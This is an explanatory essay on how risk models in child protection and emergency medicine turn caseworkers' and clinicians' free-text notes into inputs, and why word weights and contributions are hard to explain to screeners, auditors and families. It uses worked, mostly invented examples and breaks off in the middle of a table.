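# Explaining risk predictions that draw on free-text notes

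## Risk scores, case notes and the people who must understand them

In the United States, a report of suspected child abuse or neglect often starts with a call to a hotline. A teacher, doctor, relative or neighbor describes a concern, and a call screener at the local child protection agency decides whether to send an investigator. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) reports that agencies receive more than 3.6 million of these reports, known as referrals, every year. Screeners often decide without anyone having visited or spoken to the family. In some counties they also see a score from a risk model, a statistical model that uses a person's records to estimate the chance of a bad outcome, in this case a child's removal from home. Hospitals use risk models too, for instance to estimate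 a patient's chance of dying after intensive care.

Most risk models in child protection take their inputs from fixed data fields, such as a child's age or the number of earlier referrals. These inputs are called structured features, and a model that uses only them is a structured-only model. Case files also hold notes, the free text in which caseworkers describe visits, phone calls and their own impressions. A model that uses both structured features and notes is a hybrid model. Adding notes may make a score more accurate, but it may also make the score harder to explain to the people who act on it, check it or live with its consequences.

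### What the screener sees

Researchers have studied the Allegheny Family Screening Tool especially closely. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania (Pittsburgh and its surroundings, 1.2 million people) introduced it for hotline screening in August 2016. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), two of whom helped build the tool, describe the screening process in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. State staff first sort the referrals by allegation. Those that meet the legal definition of abuse always get an investigation. The rest, mostly allegations of neglect, go to a county screener, who reads the allegation, looks up the family's history in the county's data warehouse and then runs the tool. A supervisor reviews the screener's recommendation. Allegheny County DHS (2024), which runs the hotline, reports more than 80 decisions a day.

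The tool calculates a score from 1 to 20 for each child in the home. The screener sees only the highest score, or for some referrals no score. The investigator who later visits the home never learns the score. Under the rules the county described in April 2024, if the score is 18 or more and there is a child under 16 in the household, the software shows a "high-risk protocol" label and defaults to an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, it shows a low-risk label and defaults to no investigation. Supervisors can override both defaults, and the cut-offs have changed over the years.

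Allegheny County DHS's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The model predicts a narrower outcome, a court-ordered removal from home within two years, assuming the county investigates the referral. Chouldechova and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. The county can observe removals directly, but not harm. Screeners also don't make removal decisions, so a screener who trusts the score is less likely to bring about the outcome it predicts. But a court can remove a child who would have been fine at home, or leave one who is being hurt, so even a good explanation of the score explains a prediction of removal rather than of harm.

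The scale is also a ranking, which people can easily mistake for a percentage. A 20 goes to the 5% of cases with the highest estimated probability, a 19 to the next 5%, and so on. The scores cover unequal ranges of risk, so two cases that both score 19 may differ more in estimated risk than a case that scores 6 and one that scores 10. In test data for a close copy of the 2016 model, only about 50% of the Black children and about 30% of the White children who scored 20 later entered care.

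### From records to a probability

The 2016 model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. In symbols:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is one structured feature of the case, such as the number of earlier referrals. Each b is a weight, estimated from past cases and the same for every child. The constant b₀ is the starting total, before any features are added. The second line converts the total, z, which can be any number, into a probability p between 0 and 1 (e is the constant 2.718…). A feature's contribution to a child's total is its weight multiplied by the child's value for that feature.

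In an invented example, the constant is −3, each earlier referral has a weight of 0.4, and a parent's recent jail stay has a weight of 0.8. A child with three earlier referrals and a parent recently in jail gets −3 + 1.2 + 0.8 = −1, which is a probability of 27%. Without the jail record, the probability would be 14%. For a child whose other records bring the total to zero, the same jail record raises the probability from 50% to 69%. The jail record contributes 0.8 in both cases, but its effect on the probability depends on everything else in the file.

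The developers picked the 71 features in Allegheny's formula from about 800. The candidate features covered demographics and earlier contact with child protection, public welfare, jail, juvenile probation and behavioral health, for everyone named on the referral. Race is not an input. The developers fitted the model to referrals from 2010 to 2014 that the county had investigated, because nobody knows what investigating the others would have led to. In November 2018 the county switched to weights estimated with LASSO, a type of regression that penalizes the size of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero.

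Decision-tree ensembles are a popular alternative to logistic regression. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no splits on the data (more than two earlier referrals? a child under one year old?) that ends in a prediction. A single tree is easy to read but usually not very accurate, so an ensemble combines hundreds. A random forest grows each tree on a different random sample of the cases and averages the results. Boosting, which the XGBoost software made popular, grows the trees one after another, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Trees pick up combinations of factors more easily than a plain weighted sum does. For example, a jail record might matter a lot in cases involving infants and hardly at all in cases involving teenagers, and a tree can represent this without anyone specifying it beforehand.

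Researchers commonly compare models using the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who was later removed than to a randomly chosen child who wasn't. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

The AUC describes the whole ranking, but an agency has to draw a line somewhere and treat the cases above it as high-risk. Two error rates then matter. The false positive rate is the share of children who stayed home whom the model nevertheless flagged. The false negative rate is the share of removed children whom it failed to flag. Chouldechova and colleagues tested several models on 14,417 records that they had kept out of training, with the line at the riskiest 25%:

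| Model | AUC | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, all features | 0.70 | 21% | 51% |
| Copy of the 2016 model | 0.74 | 20% | 46% |
| Random forest (500 trees) | 0.77 | 20% | 42% |
| XGBoost (1,000 trees) | 0.80 | 19% | 39% |

These are corrected figures. The county's original evaluation overstated the model's performance, mainly because siblings from a single referral could appear in both the training and test data.

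Even with a 20% false positive rate, most of the children a model flags can be false positives. Suppose a county investigates 1,000 children and 130 of them later enter care, in line with the 13% that Allegheny recorded before it had the tool. At the random forest's error rates, the model flags 75 of those 130 and misses 55. It also flags 174 of the 870 children who stay home, so about seven in ten flags are false positives. Some of those investigations may still be justified, since removal isn't the only reason to investigate a family.

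Changing the threshold for flagging a case changes both error rates but not the AUC. Los Angeles County built a LASSO model from 292 features and uses it after the hotline stage to show supervisors which open investigations may need extra support. In *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues report an AUC of 0.83, higher than any in the Allegheny table. But the model flags only the top 10% of investigations, and at that threshold it misses 59% of the children who later enter foster care.

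The tree ensembles in Allegheny were more accurate but harder to read. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that anyone can write down the formula of a logistic regression, while ensembles predict "in an opaque manner". *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020) describes a team that got better results from machine learning but went back to a close relative of logistic regression because its outcomes were easier to explain. There was already tension between accuracy and readability when every input came from a fixed field.

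### Why agencies want the notes

The caller's allegation doesn't enter the Allegheny score. The model uses what county databases already hold about the people involved, so it can pick up a long history of trouble and still miss an emergency the caller has just described. Screeners, by contrast, used the details of an allegation to build a causal story about the family, and relied on that story to decide whether to follow the score, according to Allegheny County DHS's summary of interviews by Kawakami and colleagues in 2022. Caseworkers in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) also gave missing context as one of their reasons for departing from a score.

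Two families can look identical in the fixed fields, with a four-year-old, three earlier referrals and no arrests. The notes on one might record that all three referrals came from a former partner during a custody fight, and the notes on the other that the grandmother who used to look after the child has moved away. Notes describe decisions, relationships, conflicts and obstacles in the system itself, according to *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector* (2022), and few of these have their own field.

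Saxena and colleagues reviewed 50 publications on algorithms in US child welfare and found that developers mostly used whatever was easy to count. Some predictors appeared in many models with little evidence behind them. For example, there was little indication that the severity of past abuse predicts further abuse. Caseworkers were already storing detailed notes in the agencies' systems. The researchers suggested that language-processing software could extract signals from those notes, and that this might help with cases that look alike in the data but end very differently.

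That was a hypothesis, and the same group later argued against it in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023). The idea still had practical appeal, because agencies have huge collections of notes that their staff have no time to read, and they were looking for software to extract information from them. Field, Coston and colleagues (2023) reported this in *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services*, where they added notes to one county's risk model and listed reduced transparency among the dangers.

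Federal policy now favors wider use of predictive models in child welfare. In *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (March 2026), the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the US agency that funds much of this work, recommended automated risk models for hotline screening and several other uses. In May, ACF (2026) announced $6 million for pilots. Ten jurisdictions, including Indiana, were due to get roughly $600,000 each, according to the Indiana Department of Child Services' *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026). The models ACF recommends rely on information already in case management systems, which also hold the case notes.

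### Who needs an explanation, and of what

"Explain the score" can mean at least three different things, depending on who is asking.

A caseworker or screener wants to know why a particular family scored high. If the score is a weighted sum, the answer is a list of how much each item, such as earlier referrals or a jail record, contributed. The screener can then compare the list with what the caller said and judge whether the score adds anything. Allegheny's screeners had no such list. According to the same interviews, they didn't know which data went into the score or how much each item counted. Some reran the tool with slightly different data to see what would change, and one asked a researcher to explain the system to them.

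An auditor needs to know which inputs the model relies on across thousands of families, and whether it should rely on them. The auditor may be an outside evaluator, a civil rights lawyer or the agency itself. In January 2023, Fortune (2023) carried an Associated Press report that the US Justice Department was scrutinizing the Allegheny tool over concerns that it could discriminate against families with disabilities. An auditor can't settle a question like that from one family's score, and needs the model's weights and its error rates for different groups. The federal grants require some of this work. Under ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), agencies must say how they will re-examine the relative weights of a model's variables and whether their risk thresholds are appropriate.

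A family wants to know what records the agency holds about them and whether those records are wrong. A parent may care much less about the average weight of a jail record than about the fact that this one belongs to a cousin with the same name. To object, the parent has to know that the record exists and that it affected the score. Many families never even see the score. In April 2022, WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* quoted a manager in one county who called it "unethical not to share the score with families", and reported that Oregon did not share its scores.

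An answer for one of these people may be useless to another. A complete table of weights could satisfy an auditor and leave a parent with no idea what is in the file. These answers also don't establish causes, so they can't show what would make the child safer. Chouldechova and colleagues caution that even the simplest model can only show which input values combined to produce a high prediction.

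With a structured-only model built as a weighted sum, though, the caseworker, the auditor and the family could at least start from the same sheet, which would list 71 named inputs, the weight of each and the family's own values. The Allegheny interviews suggest that agencies don't always hand that sheet over, but they could. In a hybrid model, the inputs also include words that a caseworker typed about the family, perhaps years earlier and for some other purpose. Words like "grandmother" or "refused" don't mean the same thing in every file, as "three earlier referrals" does. The question is whether the available methods of explanation can still show all three parties what went into the score once the notes are added.

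## How a note becomes model input

A risk model works on numbers, so developers first have to convert notes into numbers. Each step discards some of the note's information, which can't be recovered later to explain the score. Field and colleagues describe these steps in detail for an unnamed US county's hotline model.

The county provided 3.1 million contact notes, which caseworkers, supervisors and outside service providers wrote between about 2010 and November 2020. Most of the notes record a phone call or a face-to-face visit. The average note is 157 tokens long. A token is the unit of text a model processes, either a whole word or part of one. A typical case has 128 notes, and one case had 4,831.

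Only a fraction of this text went into the risk models. The researchers trained the models on referrals that the county investigated between April 2010 and July 2014, treating each child in each referral as a separate case. This produced 28,769 training cases, each with 818 structured features. Only 7,893 of the cases (27%) had any usable notes.

### One note, step by step

Suppose the hotline receives a referral about a four-year-old called Maya. Ten months earlier, after a different referral, a caseworker typed this (invented) note:

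> MGM called. She said paramour hit M in front of Maya. M denied this. M said paramour moved out. Maya had no marks. Ruby next door can watch Maya on Fridays.

MGM is the maternal grandmother, M is the mother, and "paramour" is an old-fashioned word for a lover, here the mother's boyfriend. The note contains an accusation, a denial, a change in the household and an offer of help.

To choose which notes to use, the researchers started with those from earlier cases and referrals that listed the child as a client. They kept the ones from the previous 365 days that contained the child's first name. Agency staff had suggested the one-year window, and in early tests it improved the models more than longer or shorter windows did.

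Maya's note passes both filters. It would have failed if the caseworker had written it three months earlier, or had written "the child" instead of "Maya". The second failure could be common, because caseworkers in this county use so many acronyms that many clients' names never appear in the notes. The name filter can also let in a note that is mostly about Maya's brother, if it contains her name. Someone looking at the finished input can't tell which notes the filters dropped. All the notes come from before the new referral, so the model has no access to what the caller has just said.

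Next, the researchers expanded common acronyms using a list they had put together with the agency. A list like theirs would change "M" to "mother" and "MGM" to "maternal grandmother", so "M" and "mother" would count as the same word. But the model's input would no longer match the text in the file. If an explanation listed "grandmother" as an important word, a parent would not find it in an original note that said "MGM".

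Next, the researchers deleted the first and last names of clients in the county's records, then used SpaCy, an off-the-shelf language program, to find and mask the names of other people and places. This removes "Maya" but might leave "Ruby", because programs like SpaCy often miss names that are also ordinary words. In a separate test on client names in the county's notes, SpaCy missed between 17% and 39% of them, depending on the type of record, the client's race, and whether it was looking for full or first names.

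Masking names protects privacy, and it keeps a model from treating a particular surname as a warning sign. It also makes the people in a note harder to tell apart. If SpaCy does catch "Ruby", and we ignore punctuation and any placeholders, the note now reads:

> maternal grandmother called she said paramour hit mother in front of mother denied this mother said paramour moved out had no marks next door can watch on fridays

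A person could still guess most of the story from this, but the next step makes that much harder. The researchers used a "bag of words", which records how often each word occurs but not where. Maya's note becomes a list: "mother" three times, "paramour" twice, "said" twice, and 21 other words once each. If the grandmother had said that the mother hit the paramour, the list would be the same. The list also includes "no" and "marks" but doesn't connect them.

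The counts also combine all of a child's selected notes, so a reader can't tell from them whether "hit" and "paramour" came from the same sentence or from two notes written months apart by different people. The counts leave out words outside the model's vocabulary, which Field and colleagues set at 10,000 words.

### Turning counts into TF-IDF values

Raw counts have an obvious problem: the most frequent words are often the least informative. "Mother" is the most frequent word in Maya's note, but it probably appears in nearly every family's notes. TF-IDF, short for "term frequency times inverse document frequency", deals with this by giving a word a high value when it is frequent in one document and rare in the others. Field and colleagues don't specify which version they used. A common one is the default in scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and scikit-learn's *Feature extraction*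 gives it as:

tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × idf(t)

idf(t) = ln((1 + n) / (1 + df(t))) + 1

Here t is a word and d is a document, meaning all the selected notes for one child. The term frequency, tf(t, d), is the number of times the word occurs in that document. n is the total number of documents, and df(t) is the number that contain the word. A word that appears in every document has an idf of 1, and rarer words have higher values.

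Suppose Maya has only this one note, and the model's developers calculated idf from the 7,893 training cases with text. With invented figures for how many of those cases contain each word, three of her words come out like this:

| Word | Count for Maya | Cases containing the word | idf | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paramour | 2 | 400 | 3.98 | 7.96 |
| mother | 3 | 7,500 | 1.05 | 3.15 |
| hit | 1 | 1,500 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

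"Paramour" now has more than twice the value of "mother", although it occurs less often.

By default, scikit-learn then rescales the values so that long documents don't automatically get larger numbers. It divides each value by the square root of the sum of the squared values. If these three words were the whole vocabulary, the divisor would be 8.96 and the value for "paramour" would become 0.89.

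Suppose "furniture" is also in the vocabulary, and a caseworker adds a second note, about helping the family find some. If "furniture" has a TF-IDF of 8 before rescaling and the new note contains no other vocabulary words, the divisor rises to 12.0. The value for "paramour" then falls by a quarter, to 0.66, even though nobody has written anything new about the boyfriend.

Maya's value for "paramour" depends on every other vocabulary word in her notes and on how many other families' notes contain "paramour". To check it, a caseworker would need her selected notes, the vocabulary and the word statistics for the whole training set. Structured features don't usually depend on other data in this way. If Maya has three earlier referrals, the count stays at three when someone adds a jail record to her file.

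### The hidden shortlist

The researchers then had 10,000 word columns and 818 structured features. A model trained on all of them did not use the structured features, so they shortened the word list. They trained a logistic regression on the text alone, which gave each word a weight, and kept the 500 words with the highest weights and the 500 with the lowest. They then recalculated TF-IDF for these 1,000 words and added them to the structured features, for a total of 1,818 inputs. The final hybrid model was a random forest of 500 trees, which they chose because it predicted better than the alternatives they tried.

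The researchers don't explain why the longer list outweighed the structured features, but how random forests work suggests a reason. At each split, a tree typically considers only a random selection of the inputs and picks the best one. Structured features make up 45% of the inputs when the list has 1,000 words but less than 8% when it has 10,000, so with the longer list, a tree would have few or no structured features to choose from at many splits.

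If this is right, the length of the word list affects how much influence the notes have on the scores. A list of 200 or 3,000 words might have produced a different balance between what the databases record and what caseworkers wrote. The cut was a reasonable fix for a real problem. But someone who receives only the finished model, with its 1,818 inputs, cannot tell that the developers had to make this choice, or how a different choice would have changed the scores.

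The logistic regression that selected the words did not use the structured features. It could therefore keep a word like "probation" even if that word mostly repeats what the juvenile probation fields already contain. Another word might be a useful warning sign only for infants, and the regression could give it a middling weight and drop it because the children's ages were not included. Trees are good at finding such combinations of word and age, but they can't use a word that has already been dropped.

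The forest doesn't use the text-only model's weights either. It takes in the 1,000 columns of TF-IDF values with no label marking a word as raising or lowering risk. A word selected because it lowered the text-only model's prediction can therefore raise some children's scores in the forest, depending on their other inputs.

"Paramour" was among the heavily weighted words in the study, so it would probably be on the list. If "hit" is also on the list but "denied" and "moved" aren't, the model's input would include the accusation in Maya's note but not the mother's answer. The model's developers could discover this by comparing the list with the note, but a screener who sees only a score couldn't.

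For the 73% of training cases without usable notes, all 1,000 word columns contain zeros. A zero for "paramour" can therefore mean that the notes don't use the word, that the family has no notes, that the notes are more than a year old or never mention the child by name, or that the county expunged the family's earlier records.

### Pieces, cut-offs and vectors

Neural networks can keep the word order that a bag of words discards. Field and colleagues tried one that other researchers had designed for assigning codes to medical notes, and another that used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model trained on large amounts of general text. Both predicted less accurately than the study's word-count models, perhaps because there were so few training cases. The kind of model also affects what a reader can recover.

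RoBERTa uses byte-pair encoding to split text into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. *Words and Tokens* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains the method with a tiny training text of words such as "new", "renew" and "reset". The algorithm starts with single characters and finds the pair that most often occurs side by side, here "n" and "e". It joins them into one token, "ne", then repeats the process and joins "ne" and "w" into "new". After tens of thousands of rounds on a large body of text, common words are mostly single tokens, while rarer words remain in pieces.

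Whether a word counts as rare depends on the text the developers used to build the vocabulary. "Paramour" is unusual in general English, so RoBERTa's tokenizer splits it into "param" and "our". It also splits "custody" into "c", "ust" and "ody", and "lice" into "l" and "ice". The network can still make predictions from split words because it can learn what the pieces mean together, but splitting complicates an explanation that gives each token its own number. For example, a caseworker could reasonably be confused to learn that "our" had raised Maya's score.

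RoBERTa also had a length limit of 512 tokens. The researchers joined each child's notes together and kept only the last 512, which is roughly three average notes. An average referral in the county has eight or nine notes, so even one earlier referral would usually exceed the limit. The researchers also tried selecting the most relevant sentences and processing the text in sections, but simply cutting it off worked better. (For the medical-coding network the limit was 3,000 tokens.)

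If caseworkers wrote several routine notes after the grandmother's call, RoBERTa's input would not include the note about it. The cut can also fall in the middle of a note. If it fell just after "M denied this", the input would include the boyfriend moving out but not the accusation or the denial. The forest, by contrast, used words from the whole year but not their order.

A neural network represents words or longer passages as lists of numbers called embeddings. It learns these numbers from the contexts in which words appear, so words with similar uses get similar lists. "Paramour" and "boyfriend" can have similar embeddings, whereas in a bag of words they are separate, unrelated columns. Older methods give each word one fixed embedding, but in models like RoBERTa the embedding depends on the surrounding text, so "belt" can have different embeddings in a note about a car seat and a note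 about a beating.

The drawback of embeddings is that their dimensions have no names. A word column has a heading, such as "paramour", but Jurafsky and Martin (2025) write in *Embeddings* that the dimensions of a learned word embedding "don't have a clear interpretation". RoBERTa condensed each child's truncated notes into a single vector, which the researchers attached to the 818 structured features before the final step of the prediction. If an auditor printed out all of these numbers, the 818 features would have labels such as "number of earlier referrals", but the numbers from the notes would be identifiable only by their position in the vector.

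The length limits mostly no longer matter. Limits of 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages of text by Anthropic's estimate, were already common in 2025. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, accepts a million tokens. An average case in the county Field and colleagues studied comes to about 20,000 tokens, so the whole file would fit many times over. Models that only produce embeddings still tend to have lower limits. Google's *Gemini Embedding 2 model* (2026) lists a maximum of 8,192 tokens, or about 50 average notes, and an output of 128 to 3,072 numbers.

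Agencies can't always use the largest models, because case notes are too sensitive to send to an outside company. For this reason, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1, a model with downloadable weights, on local machines when they worked with a Canadian child welfare agency for *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*. They used it to track whether families were making progress toward the goals in their service plans, rather than to score risk. The tools could flag signs of progress, but they missed developments that a trained social worker would have to interpret.

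A longer limit fixes the problem of missing notes but makes predictions harder to explain. An explanation of RoBERTa's prediction had to account for at most 512 tokens, while one for a prediction from an average complete file would have to account for about 20,000, and the numbers inside the model would be no easier to interpret.

### Is a word really harder to read than a field?

Part of the difficulty is the number of inputs. Allegheny's 2016 formula had 71, and the hybrid forest had 1,818. But a long list of clear inputs would mostly be tedious to read, and words have problems that a shorter list wouldn't solve.

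People use different words for the same thing. Maya's caseworker wrote "paramour", and others might have written "boyfriend", "partner" or "mom's friend". In a bag of words, each term has its own column, so the influence of an unrelated man in the home is spread over several inputs, and each may look unimportant by itself. With a structured feature for "unrelated adult in household", they would all tick the same box.

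Word counts also handle negation poorly, because "no marks" and "marks" both add one to the count for "marks" even though they have opposite meanings. Developers can reduce the problem by also counting pairs of words, an option in scikit-learn, so that "no marks" gets its own column. This makes the vocabulary much larger, and it still fails on "no bruises or other marks", where "no" and "marks" are not next to each other.

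A count also doesn't record who did what to whom. Field and colleagues point out that substance abuse by a parent differs from substance abuse by a child, and a column for "drug" can't distinguish them. Most structured features specify the person, as in "parent recently in jail".

A word's meaning can depend on who wrote it. One caseworker might write "concerns" in every note, while another saves it for emergencies. "Refused" and "declined" can describe the same conversation with a mother who didn't want to let someone in. The word may also not be the caseworker's own. Field and colleagues read through notes and found that the writers often repeated the words of people they had interviewed, sometimes without quotation marks. In Maya's case, "hit" is the grandmother's word for something the caseworker didn't witness.

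Neural networks can handle some of this better because they can learn that "paramour" and "boyfriend" are related and can use word order to connect "no" with "marks". But this helps the prediction more than it helps the reader, who can't tell from a vector whether the network got the negation right.

A developer might object that this comparison understates how opaque structured features are. A forest with 818 administrative variables is opaque as well, since nobody can read 500 trees and work out why Maya scored 17. Some administrative variables are obscure even to the staff who enter them. The 1,000 words, by contrast, would fit on a few pages, and anyone can understand "spank" or "unexcused". An auditor could go through the list in an afternoon and remove words that should not affect a risk score.

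Much of this objection is correct. The forest was already opaque without notes, and a published word list would be better than no list. But the objection is weaker if a simple weighted sum replaces the forest. That change solves most of the problem for a model that uses only structured data, because the reader can check each input against the county's records.

It solves much less for the words. The reader can multiply the weight for "paramour" by 0.66 to get its exact contribution to Maya's total. But the result would be the same whether the boyfriend hit her mother, her mother hit him, or the caseworker wrote the same words in some other order. To find out what the caseworker wrote, the reader has to go back to the notes, and families usually don't know what the notes contain.

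A count of earlier referrals also leaves out information, such as who made the calls, so the difference is one of degree. But two clerks with the same records should arrive at the same count. The role of "paramour" in Maya's file depends on the sentence around it, which the bag of words does not preserve.

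## Reading the weights a model gives to words

When a risk model adds up weighted inputs, whether words or structured features, anyone with the weights and the input values can redo the sum. But the weights can change a lot when the training data or the word list changes a little, and readers can easily misinterpret them. Developers often treat word weights as easy to explain because the sum can be checked. *AI for Regulatory Affairs* (2025), which compares models that classify medical devices from text, describes logistic regression's explanations as stable and coherent "by design".

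### One weight for everyone, one contribution per child

As with a structured feature, a word's weight is the same for every child, while its contribution also depends on its TF-IDF value in that child's notes. In this invented example, a hybrid logistic regression scores a boy called Leo:

| Input | Weight | Leo's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting total | | | −2.0 |
| Earlier referrals | 0.3 | 3 | +0.9 |
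| "heroin" | 1.5 | 0.40 | +0.6 |
| "custody" | 1.2 | 0.25 | +0.3 |
| "school" | −0.8 | 0.25 | −0.2 |
| Total | | | −0.4 |

A total of −0.4 is a probability of about 40%. Without "heroin" the total would be −1.0, or about 27%. (Deleting a word also slightly raises the rescaled values of the others, but here the answer is still about 27%.)

Another child's notes might be much longer and mention heroin once, for a value of 0.1, so the same weight adds only 0.15. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) ranks the words in a document by their contributions, and lists the words that support a prediction separately from those that count against it. For a prediction that Leo will enter care, "heroin" and "custody" would go on the first list and "school" on the second.

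Suppose the caseworker had written "no sign of heroin". The word "heroin" still occurs once, so if the rest of the notes are similar, it still has a value of 0.4 and adds 0.6. This raises Leo's probability by 13 points, even though the caseworker looked for the drug and didn't find it. A negative weight for "no" wouldn't fix this, because it would apply equally to "no food in the house".

Konieczka, Żukowska-Karolak and Kłosiewicz (2026), in *Initial Emergency Department Triage Narratives for Predicting Hospital Admission*, published real weights of this kind. They used the short notes that staff at a Polish emergency department write when a patient arrives, together with age, vital signs and other structured features. One logistic regression predicts admission to hospital, and another predicts intensive care or death within seven days. The text inputs are single words and pairs of neighboring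 words, without Polish accents. Some of the weights are:

| Term | Meaning | Outcome | Weight | Notes containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| na | on, for, to | Admission | +2.783 | 23,021 |
| okulistyki | of ophthalmology | Admission | +2.251 | 98 |
| bol | pain | Admission | −2.966 | 18,495 |
| odwodnienie | dehydration | Intensive care or death | +0.690 | 46 |
| kontaktu | contact | Intensive care or death | +0.646 | 177 |
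| uraz glowy | head injury | Intensive care or death | −0.389 | 1,208 |

The preposition "na" has the largest positive weight in the admission model. It appears in almost half of the 51,735 notes used to build that model, so its TF-IDF value is low. Under scikit-learn's default formula, one mention of "okulistyki" would have about four times the TF-IDF value of one mention of "na" in the same note, so it would add about three times as much to the total despite its smaller weight.

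Contributions can also change when staff write differently, even if the weights stay the same. The median note in this hospital shrank from 124 characters in November 2025 to 55 in December. If the words are about equally common, rescaling makes each word in the shorter note contribute roughly 1.5 times as much as a word in the longer one.

### What the sum explains

The contributions show exactly how this model reached this total, which few other methods of explaining a prediction can do. If a clerk finds that one of Leo's three referrals belongs to another family, anyone can subtract 0.3 to get the new score.

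The weights don't explain what causes the outcome. In the admission model, "bol" ("pain") has a weight of −2.966, which lowers the predicted chance of admission, but pain itself doesn't prevent admission. The study covered only patients whom staff had put in the three less urgent categories, and perhaps many of those in pain had minor injuries that didn't require a hospital stay. Konieczka and colleagues warn that their coefficients are not causal effects.

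The contributions also don't show what the writer meant. "Kontaktu", a form of the Polish word for "contact", raises the predicted risk of intensive care or death. Polish uses this form after "no" and "without", so the weight probably comes from notes about patients who were not responding. The model can benefit from this pattern without representing the negation. The same form would also raise the predicted risk in a note that used it to describe normal contact.

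Overlapping terms make the weights even harder to read. A note containing "uraz glowy" also contains "uraz" (injury) and "glowy" (of the head), which have weights of −0.529 and −0.581. To see how much the phrase changed the score, a reader has to multiply each of the three terms' weights by that term's value and add the results.

### How little a short list explains

In an appendix on how RoBERTa splits words, Field and colleagues list words that had the highest or lowest weights in their text-only logistic regressions, including "lice", "furniture", "paramour" and "unexcused". The list doesn't separate the high weights from the low ones or show their signs, so a reader can't tell which words raised the predicted risk and which lowered it.

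A reader could easily invent a story for either direction. "Furniture" could raise the prediction because caseworkers describe homes without any, or lower it because they mention furniture when helping a family settle in. "Unexcused" could point to neglect, or to a teenager who skips school but is in no danger of removal. The researchers printed the list to illustrate tokenization, not to explain the model, but parents would learn very little if an agency published its "most important words" in this form.

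Signs help, but they aren't enough. For separate models that used notes from the current investigation, Field and colleagues list the terms with the highest weights, so the direction is clear. Some of the terms are shortened forms such as "author" and "physic", which could come from "authorize" or "authority", and from "physical" or "physician". (Others, such as "placement", may record the agency's own decisions.)

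A short list can even mislead readers about whether the notes raised or lowered a score. The words shown for Leo add 0.7 in total. Suppose his notes also contain 60 ordinary words that the table left out, each with a weight of −0.2 and a value of 0.1. Each subtracts 0.02, so together they subtract 1.2. Leo's total is then −1.6, a probability of 17%. His structured features alone would give 25%, so the notes lowered his score, although the three words shown appear to raise it.

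A display could avoid this by adding a line such as "all other words: −1.2". The full list of weights is usually too long to show. The Polish admission model has 9,104 predictors, and the researchers published only the 50 highest and 50 lowest text weights. They don't distribute the full vocabulary or the fitted model, so an outsider can't recompute a patient's score.

### When words share, trade or reverse their weights

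Caseworkers who write "heroin" may often write "needles" as well. Suppose the two words always appear together, with values of 0.40 and 0.36, and the training data support a joint contribution of 0.6. Many pairs of weights would produce it, for example:

| Weight for "heroin" | Weight for "needles" | Joint contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1.67 | 0.6 |
| 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 3.00 | −1.67 | 0.6 |

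As long as the words keep appearing together in this proportion, all four models give every child the same score. But "needles" looks irrelevant in the first model, important in the second and third, and like a sign of lower risk in the fourth.

The penalty used in training helps determine which version the developers get. LASSO uses an L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of the weights. The first row has the lowest sum, 1.5, so LASSO keeps "heroin" and drops "needles". An L2 penalty adds up the squares instead. The sum of squares is 2.25 in the first row but only about 1.25 in the third, so L2 splits the weight between the two words. (Both penalties also shrink the weights overall, which this example ignores.)

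Field and colleagues and the Polish researchers both used L2. With LASSO, a weight of zero doesn't mean that a word is unrelated to the outcome. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) find in *The Attribution Impossibility* that LASSO keeps one member of each group of correlated inputs and drops the rest. Which one it keeps can depend on small chance differences in the data. If a developer's sample happened to favor "needles", LASSO would keep that word and drop "heroin".

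If LASSO has kept "heroin" and dropped "needles", a family's note that mentions only needles adds nothing to the score. *Automatically assessing oral narratives of Afrikaans and isiXhosa children* (Louw, Sharratt and colleagues, 2025) used LASSO to score stories told by preschool children. In one Afrikaans model, LASSO set more than 1,140 weights to zero and left 55. The words for "happy", "eat" and "angry" were among those with the largest weights in Afrikaans. If LASSO had dropped a synonym for "happy", a child who used it would have received no credit for that word.

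Some developers remove overlapping words before training. In *Automated Prediction of Glasgow Coma Scale Scores From Unstructured Electronic Health Records*, Fernandes, Turley and colleagues (2026) used hospital patients' daily notes to estimate how conscious the patients were. They first removed highly correlated terms, and then an elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties, kept 541 of the remaining 2,708 features. The terms removed in the first step can't appear on any list of weights, even if they were informative. Each text input is 1 if a term is present and 0 if it isn't, so a term contributes either its whole weight or nothing, which makes this model easier to read than a TF-IDF model.

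A weight can also change sign when a related word enters the model. In this invented county, a model records only whether each word appears in a child's notes:

| Words in the notes | Children | Entered care |
|---|---|---|
| "heroin" and "treatment" | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| "heroin" only | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| "treatment" only | 50 | 2 (4%) |
| Neither | 650 | 52 (8%) |

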